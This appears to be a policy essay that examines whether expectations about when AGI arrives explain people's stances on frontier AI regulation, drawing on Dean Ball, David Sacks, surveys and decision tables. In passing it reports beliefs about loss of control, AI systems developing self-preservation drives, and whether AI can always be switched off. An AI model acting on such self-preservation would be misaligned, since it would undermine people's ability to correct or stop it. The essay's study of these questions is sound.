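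Ball's view of quantum computing is the clearest evidence that his support for early government action depends on how well people understand a problem, not on how soon he expects it. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most online communication. Nobody had built one when he gave the interview, but he approved of governments setting standards for new encryption early, because the danger is well understood and has a known solution. He put biosecurity and cyberdefence in the same category, though he thought their problems were less sharply defined. He can therefore favour early action on a threat that may be far off and be cautious about acting on one he expects soon.

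He and many supporters of strict rules also disagree about what would happen after AGI arrived. He thinks an AI system is unlikely to decide on its own to harm people, because a system seeking power would do better by creating economic value than by starting a violent uprising. Wiblin guessed that the best predictor of people's views on AI governance is probably how plausible they find loss of control. Yann LeCun fits this pattern too, since he opposed rules and predicted that machines smarter than people would do our bidding.

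### What Ball says now

In June 2026 Ball set out his fullest programme in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional. He wanted Congress to turn the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Private auditors licensed by the government would check whether companies followed their own safety plans, and how they were using AI to build better AI. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with some protection from lawsuits.

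Ball wrote this while the government was holding back new models. It had just restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. He complained that nobody, including the officials who granted permission, knew what a company had to do to get it. The administration had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, then fired him within days. Most of the centre's remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis.

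Ball called the security concerns serious and agreed with the administration that something had to be done. He blamed officials and outside allies who had played down the risks, including whoever described catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion" in a leaked executive order. He also recalled that people in AI policy had spent three years saying the government should learn about the risks early, so that it wouldn't overreact when they appeared.

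That is close to the argument supporters of early rules make about lead time. It is in tension with his remark to 80,000 Hours six months earlier that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

Ball accepts the objection that his audits would only hold companies to standards they wrote themselves, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the leading companies are best placed to start. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which he called very close to his plan, went further. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, its auditors would also judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, though the bill didn't appear to force the company to follow their advice.

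Ball had a personal interest in the outcome. About a week before the essay appeared, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that he will lead a new team there called Strategic Futures. His plan would replace a system that was delaying OpenAI's products. He said that the essay did not represent OpenAI's views, and he had been writing about private auditors for 18 months, so the job doesn't explain the idea. It is still a reason to check his claims about the harm done by delay.

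In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast from the same month, Ball showed interest in having the Federal Trade Commission say publicly that it wouldn't treat a narrow agreement between AI companies to slow down as an illegal cartel. This would be a much more drastic step than audits, though companies would still decide whether to slow down. He expects AI's self-improvement to be gradual but wanted to be careful in case he was wrong. This is one of the few signs that his forecasts about AI affect his views on strong measures.

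### People who moved differently

Geoffrey Hinton's case supports the view that dates matter. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Fortune (2024) lists him among the supporters of SB 1047. But he had not campaigned against AI rules, so his case doesn't show what happens when an opponent's forecast changes. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, which changed both how dangerous he thought they were and how soon he expected them.

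Gary Marcus is a sceptic about AGI who wants strict rules. In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee for a safety review, similar to the approval process for medicines, before companies released AI systems widely, and for an agency to monitor the systems afterwards. In September 2026 he was still disputing that OpenAI's newest model was AGI. His scepticism is part of his reason for wanting rules, because he thinks companies are selling powerful systems they can't make reliable. He wants protection from the flawed systems already in use, even if AGI is distant.

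Fei-Fei Li moved towards regulation but did not give a forecast as her reason. After opposing SB 1047, she helped lead the group that advised Newsom. The group recommended evidence-gathering and transparency, with no duty to shut a model down, so Transformer overstated the similarity when it judged that the recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from liability. A group report also doesn't show how far any one member changed her mind.

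James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth writer, kept his position after Anthropic announced Mythos, arguing in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026) that the model had changed the political debate but not "the right answer". His title leaves room for the government to assess models, so his position was fairly moderate. He could hold it even if he thought dangerous AI was close, because he only had to believe that licensing was a bad way to deal with it.

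| Person | Forecast | Position on frontier rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball | No date in 2024, superintelligence 80% to 90% likely within 20 years in 2025 | Opposed SB 1047, then supported SB 53 and audits |
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more, then much sooner by 2023 | Supported SB 1047 |
| Marcus | Still disputed in 2026 that AGI had arrived | Wanted safety reviews and an agency in 2023 |
| Li | Not a reason for her position | Opposed SB 1047, then helped to write advice for a lighter law |
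| Pethokoukis | Not a reason for his position | Opposed licensing after Mythos |

Five people can show that a combination of views is possible, but not how common it is. Someone who decides that AGI is close and dangerous soon stops being known as a sceptic, so a list of well-known sceptics overrepresents people who didn't change their minds. Professional policy writers also have a reason to present their views as consistent. It would be better to ask a large group of opponents of regulation for their forecasts and their positions on the same laws, then ask them again two years later.

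The Trump administration changed course more sharply than anyone else in the table. It seems to have reacted to what an existing model could do, as Ball did when he tried o1, rather than to a forecast. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, recalls someone from the national security world telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos", and he describes the resulting policy as an improvised licensing regime.

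### Why shorter timelines changed so little

The best explanation for Ball is that other reasons mattered more to him than timelines. He told 80,000 Hours that he entered the field partly to defend open models, because he feared that a few AI companies would become too powerful. In public he talked more about innovation and the spread of technology, since those arguments made sense to people at the time. One of his main criticisms of SB 1047 concerned the new state regulator in its early drafts. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* predicted that the regulator's staff would lack expertise and face political pressure.

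Both fears grow as powerful AI gets closer. Someone who distrusts the state has more to lose from government control of a superintelligence five years away than from control of a chatbot. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ball warned that a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to very scary outcomes for civil liberties. A shorter timeline can therefore make an opponent of regulation more worried about both AI and regulators, and these effects may roughly cancel out.

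But these reasons can change too. Ball now calls himself a "spiritual supporter" of open digital models and says the economics and national security realities are "pretty rough". If open models were his strongest reason for opposing early rules, that reason has weakened as models have become more dangerous.

Ball's 2024 date is unknown, so his forecast may have moved too little to matter. His level of confidence is more useful evidence. He gives superintelligence at least an 80% chance within 20 years, while the expert panel's median for AGI is 2050. Someone with his forecast who had relied mainly on the long-timeline argument would have had to abandon it, but Ball did not need to.

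The least flattering explanation is that people find new reasons for a position they already hold. Astral Codex Ten accused SB 1047's opponents of this. Many had called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to crush their rivals, and the blog's author doesn't think any of them retracted the charge after OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. He supported the bill and relied on his own impression, so this is weak evidence. Ball's record is mixed. In 2024 he argued for waiting partly because progress might stall, and in 2025 because it might transform government, which looks as if he had settled on waiting and then sought reasons for it. But he had also said that he would support a better bill once there was evidence of danger, and he did. He later criticised former colleagues in the administration for ignoring the risks.

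A change in the definition of AGI can also shorten a timeline without making anyone more worried. The economist Tyler Cowen said in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. That August he wrote in the Marginal Revolution post *David Sacks is correct* that he was quite pleased with GPT-5, but that it did not support the more extreme predictions about AI, whether destructive or utopian. He thought AGI had arrived and the world looked much the same, so he saw little reason to fear a catastrophe from it.

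Ball uses "superintelligence" in a similarly modest way. He counts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a narrow superintelligence that already exists. He defines general superintelligence as a system that is reliably better than people at all cognitive work, and he doubts that it could design advanced nanomachines by thought alone or take over overnight. When he calls superintelligence very likely, he is predicting something much less dangerous than many supporters of strict rules fear.

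## Why do opponents cite both long and short timelines?

Someone can consistently say that AGI is far off and that America must win an AI race, because a race for customers doesn't require AGI to be close. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar, has made both kinds of claim. In August 2025 he said that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI were wrong. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race. In August 2026, after leaving the job, he attacked the idea of a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

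### What Sacks said

Sacks posted his remarks on take-off just after OpenAI released GPT-5, and Marginal Revolution reprinted them. He used "rapid take-off" to mean that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, with the best models scoring about the same on tests, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and each model developing its own strengths.

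These are reasons to doubt that one company will dominate the technology, but they are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since several companies could reach it within months of each other. Sacks came closer to giving a timeline when he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", but he gave no date. In the same post he wrote that competition among five American companies "helps America win the AI race". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* also quoted his caveat that the race was highly dynamic and things could change.

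Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, made a stronger claim the same month, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi (2025), who quotes him in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, thought this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. But he objected that people were using the claim to plan as if AGI were decades away.

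A single disappointing product can't show that AGI is decades away. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was exactly on METR's trend for the length of software tasks, and expressed concern that the launch would give people like Sacks a false sense of security. It also reported a METR finding that supports the sceptics, that AI agents often write code that works but that nobody can use without fixing it first. Krishnan was following a wider change of mood. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been eager to say early in 2025 that AGI was imminent, but by August was calling the term unhelpful.

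At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that 1,200 different state AI laws would clamp down on innovation and that "we could lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He also blamed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. Seven months later, in an argument with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, he wrote that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

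Sacks didn't rely on a date for AGI on either occasion. In August 2026 he called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", about a year after calling AGI overhyped. The technology had improved a great deal in between, and he had feared centralisation all along. His 2025 post described a marriage of corporate and state power as the most likely dystopian outcome. Someone with that fear would probably oppose an AI regulator whether AGI was two years away or fifty.

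### Which race?

Sacks's statements are consistent if he meant a race to sell American AI to the world, but they would conflict if he meant a race to build AGI first, which is urgent only if AGI is fairly close. The Guardian's *'It's missing something'* (2025) quotes a version of the market-race view, that the winner will be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly. The speaker added that whoever establishes leadership in a market is "difficult to supplant", as Huawei had shown with 5G networks.

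| | Race to build AGI first | Race for customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does AGI have to be near? | Yes, for the race to be urgent | No |
| Which rules would slow a company most? | Limits on training and on using models internally | Delays before release |
| What does second place cost? | Possibly a permanent loss of power | Sales and influence, perhaps for years |

Approval queues would hurt a company mostly in the race for customers. They would do less harm in a race to AGI, because the company could train its next model while it waited, although it would have less revenue to pay for the training.

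An opponent who means the race for customers has a coherent position, but the argument is less frightening. Losing customers to Chinese models would hurt American companies and might weaken American influence, but that is a much smaller loss than a rival government getting superintelligence first. Legislators can weigh it against the risk of a catastrophe as they would any other commercial cost.

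If companies keep overtaking one another, as Sacks's own evidence suggests, a country that falls behind can catch up. Axios similarly noted that Google came to dominate internet search after others seemed to have won the market. Huawei is a better example for Sacks's side, but replacing a national phone network is probably much harder than switching to another AI model.

Kahn disputes the claim that China faces no constraints, because its rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. This only partly answers the claim, since those rules don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. He also reports that after the June order on Anthropic's Fable 5, the British government was assessing the cost of losing access to American models. When competing for customers, a predictable rule could do less damage than sudden government intervention.

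The date of AGI matters much more for chip exports. In 2025 the administration wanted to let Nvidia sell some of its AI chips to China. *AI #130*, a newsletter, called this crazy, and a reader replied that it depended on when AGI would arrive. If the critical year is 2027, the chips China buys now could decide who wins. If it is 2035, those chips will be obsolete by then, and refusing to sell them would push China to build up its own chip industry. An official who believes AGI is near and America must reach it first therefore has a strong reason to oppose the sales. Supporting them makes more sense if AGI is distant or the race is for customers.

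### Who holds which view?

Some people who expect powerful AI soon support regulation and others oppose it, and the same is true of people who think it is distant. The table gives one example of each combination.

| Powerful AI is | Stricter frontier rules | Example | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far off | Against | Yann LeCun, 2023 | It is too early to design rules, and they would entrench the big companies |
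| Far off | For | Gary Marcus, 2023 | Companies are selling powerful systems that they can't make reliable |
| Near | Against | Dean Ball, 2025 | Nobody knows what form the technology will take |
| Near | For | Dario Amodei, 2025 | Companies shouldn't have to govern themselves |

Ball is only roughly an opponent of regulation, since he opposes licensing but supports transparency laws and audits. He also doesn't mainly rely on the race argument. The Pentagon comes closer to making that argument in its January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But this is a rule for the armed forces' own use of AI, and the sentence contains no forecast.

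Anthropic had one of the shortest timelines in the industry. At the end of August 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark said that the powerful AI Dario Amodei had described would be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI, said he would be very surprised if it came that fast. That November, Amodei told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies having to regulate themselves.

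The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants more control over the technology industry, also combines the view that AGI is far off with support for strict rules. Its paper *The AGI Mythology* argues that people who promote AI and people who warn that it could end humanity both reinforce the idea of an all-powerful AI. The institute and Amodei could support the same bill despite disagreeing sharply about AI.

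People can oppose the same bill for different reasons. The campaign against SB 1047 included LeCun, who thought human-level AI needed several more breakthroughs, and investors who stressed how fast models were improving. But a legislator shouldn't count "AGI is far off" and "AGI is near, so we must race" as two separate objections, because at most one of them can apply. The more convincing she finds one, the less weight she should give the other.

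Citing both timelines is more awkward when one person does it. Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 partly because models were growing quickly, and in January 2026 he cited engineers who doubt that current systems will lead to AGI. He could consistently believe both, because models can use much more computing power every year without becoming AGI. He would contradict himself only if he said that the same milestone was both near and far.

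*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a polling report by the AI Policy Institute, puts both lines of argument in one sentence. It summarises sceptics of regulation as saying that premature rules would give up AI's benefits, such as faster drug discovery, and cede strategic ground to China. The institute uses its polling to argue for binding oversight, so the sceptics might put it differently. But the summary shows how easily the two complaints combine, since "premature" needn't refer to a date.

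### The combined argument

An opponent can also turn the two lines into a single argument that works without any forecast:

1. If powerful AI is far off, rules are needless.
2. If powerful AI is near, rules would lose the race.
3. Powerful AI is either far off or near.

Therefore, there should be no rules.

Some opponents argue that regulation is needless if timelines are long and would mean losing the race if they are short. If each of these is reason enough to reject a rule, the argument is logically valid, and it works even for someone who has no idea when powerful AI will arrive. It relies on what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle: if you would make the same choice whichever way an unknown fact turned out, you should make that choice without waiting to find out. So it is a mistake to accuse everyone who cites both timelines of hypocrisy. The argument still depends on both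 claims being true, and evidence for one does not support the other.

The claim that rules are unnecessary if powerful AI is far off restates the long-timeline argument, so it depends on that argument's other premises. One of these is that serious danger arrives only with powerful AI, and cyberattacks by present models are already evidence against it.

The claim that rules would lose the race needs more support than it usually gets. An opponent has to show that:

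- the rule would slow American companies by enough to use up their lead
- Chinese companies wouldn't face a similar delay
- coming second would be worse than the accidents the rule might prevent
- going without the rule wouldn't cause delays of its own

The attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt the last point. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A rule that prevented the attack could have saved the company time. But OpenAI also blamed the pause on the dangerous abilities of Astra, a model it said was not involved in the attack, so we don't know how much of the delay such a rule would have avoided.

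The argument can also go wrong if "rules" changes meaning partway through. People tend to call reporting duties needless and to say that licensing would lose the race. To work against a particular bill, the argument has to show that the same bill would be a mistake whether powerful AI is distant or near. A duty to publish a safety plan holds up fairly well in both cases, because it costs little if powerful AI is distant and doesn't delay a model if powerful AI is near. Licensing is much more vulnerable. It would burden companies for decades before the danger arrives in the first case, and a slow regulator could make them lose their lead in the second.

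An example with invented numbers shows when the forecast matters. Suppose legislators can calculate a rule's net benefit, in billions of dollars, both if powerful AI is far off and if it is near.

| View of the rule | Net benefit if far off | Net benefit if near | The rule is worth having if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needless if AI is far off, loses the race if it is near | −2 | −10 | Never |
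| Needless if AI is far off, protects people if it is near | −2 | +10 | The chance that AI is near is above 17% |
| Useful if AI is far off, loses the race if it is near | +1 | −10 | The chance that AI is near is below 9% |
| Useful if AI is far off, protects people if it is near | +1 | +10 | Always |

If p is the chance that powerful AI is near, the rule in the second row has an expected value of 10p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one in six. Whether a rule is worth having depends on the forecast only in the middle two rows. An opponent who has defended both "if" claims doesn't need a forecast. But if the claim about the race is false, the second row applies, and the opponent has to argue about timelines.

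The third row describes someone who sees a long timeline as a reason to regulate. This view is consistent, though opponents and supporters rarely mention it. A person could think a licensing agency would do some good if it had decades to learn its job, but a lot of harm if it had to learn during a race.

### Supporters can make the same move

Supporters of regulation also have an argument for it that doesn't depend on the timeline. If powerful AI is near, rules are urgent, and if it is far off, there is time to write them well, so governments should regulate either way. This argument is valid too, but its two claims need as much defence as the opponents' claims do.

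The claim that rules are urgent if powerful AI is near assumes that legislators can bring them into force before the danger arrives and that hastily written rules will work. If the danger were a year away, a law with a start date as distant as Illinois's would take effect too late, and urgency would be a better argument for emergency powers or an agreement among the companies.

The claim that governments have time to regulate well is an even weaker reason to pass a law now. An opponent can accept it and conclude that governments should wait, since it is almost the same as the long-timeline premise that there will be time to act later. Stuart Russell's asteroid analogy is a better argument for supporters, because he says that preparation may take longer than anyone expects, in which case there is no spare time. But that mainly supports research, hiring and drafting. Supporters need a further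 argument to justify imposing legal duties on companies this year.

Supporters can also change what they mean by "rules" partway through an argument. Someone who thinks powerful AI is near may want the power to block a model's release next month, while someone who thinks it is far off may want a well-staffed agency in ten years. A reason for one of these policies isn't automatically a reason for the other. Reporting duties are easier to defend under either forecast, since legislators can write them quickly and the reports are useful even if progress is slow.

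### Finding a decisive premise

A forecast is decisive for someone if reversing it, with their other beliefs unchanged, would change whether they support a rule. The rule has to be specific, since Dean Ball's forecast, for example, may affect whether he wants audits but not whether he wants licensing. The milestone has to be specific too, because a 20-year delay in AGI wouldn't delay cyberattacks.

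By this test, Sacks's forecast probably isn't decisive for his position, just as LeCun's and Marcus's aren't for theirs. Sacks fears centralised power whatever the timeline, though he hasn't said what he would support if he expected a rapid take-off.

One sceptic who commented on Zvi's post did not treat his forecast as decisive. He was surer than ever that large language models would not scale to AGI, yet he still gave about a 20% chance to outcomes in which they became transformative or even wiped out humanity. He thought policy should be largely the same even if they could do this without being "real" general intelligences.

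People are not very reliable at predicting what they would believe in circumstances they don't expect, so it is more informative if they say in advance what change in their forecast would matter. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, does this. He thinks a 15-year median and a 6-year median should lead to much the same decisions, because both leave a serious chance of very fast change. But he thinks strategy should change substantially if the chance of AI fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. Opponents rarely give a comparable number.

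### What surveys show

Surveys offer some evidence about how forecasts relate to other beliefs about AI, but very little about laws regulating frontier AI. The most direct question about how far away AGI is comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, for which Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field set a high bar for AGI, defining it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

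On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.86 on this statement, industry staff 2.93 and academics 3.18. Safety researchers' low score is unsurprising, since few people spend their careers on a problem they think is too distant to matter. A comment on a different survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, makes the same point about its respondents, arguing that people who worry about AI's present harms but expect AGI to be distant often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a meeting about existential risk.

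In Field's survey, 77% also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI, or they may have thought that researchers should worry about a distant danger even if nobody else should.

Field reports that the belief that AGI is too far away correlated strongly with other beliefs, and that opinions fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that future AI systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation. If these clusters are real, someone who says AGI is distant may also believe it would be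 harmless when it arrived, so evidence for shorter timelines alone might not change their mind.

In his survey, he also asked people when we should build AGI, and their answers are easy to misread as predictions of when we will. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to want AGI sooner. But people can want AGI soon and still think it is a long way off, just as they can want a cure for ageing soon without expecting one.

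The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but people who don't worry about AI also have less reason to read about AI safety.

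He also gave each person one of four short readings, including an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, which describes AGI in the near future. The readings produced no clear change in opinion, but only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so he could have missed a moderate effect. About 10% of the people he emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. He also recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme, and his questions didn't cover any law.

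In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in the arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. They used language models to break down the arguments, then compared optimists with pessimists. For existential risk, they traced each disagreement to the claims that caused it.

| Type of claim | Share of the root disagreements about existential risk | Share expected from how often speakers made such claims |
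| --- | --- | --- |
| How one thing causes another | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Forecasts therefore matter more than their share of the conversation suggests, but claims about cause and effect matter most. Forecasts also cover much more than the date of AGI. In the comparison between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, the main forecast in dispute was whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They could disagree about that even if they agreed on a date.

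The optimists' most common argument, made by ten guests, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. That is the long-timeline premise, but the study counted 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, so most of these rested on other arguments. Koçak and colleagues had two people check a sample of 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, though, and a guest who is optimistic about extinction risk doesn't necessarily oppose regulation.

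The race argument gets less support in a survey of national security practitioners, who would be expected to take it seriously. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them between April and July. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, 63% expected systems like AGI by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. If expecting AGI soon and seeing China as a rival naturally led people to oppose restrictions, this group should want to go faster.

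The report's foreword says that respondents favoured safety over speed and would not prioritise developing general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. Of those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of a catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. When asked about gaps in America's defences against AI threats, 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. But their most common concern was adversaries misusing AI, and 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

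The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, paid for the survey, and people who are worried about AI may have been more eager to take part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also mostly describe the group as a whole, so we can't tell whether the people who gave the earliest dates wanted the strictest rules. They did find more agreement on timing than on how much risk to accept.

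UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang conducted with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some participants read that human-level AI might arrive by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. The forecasts barely changed participants' support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income.

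The effect on worry was small and hard to interpret. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, while ScienceBlog reports that the 2060 forecast produced more worry. Some participants may not have believed the early dates. The experiment was also about jobs, and people might respond differently if asked whether a company should need permission to release a dangerous model.

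Perceived risk seems to predict public opinion on regulation better than beliefs about timelines do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, were more likely to support regulating it. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. Someone can see AI as a high risk because of what it already does, without expecting AGI soon.
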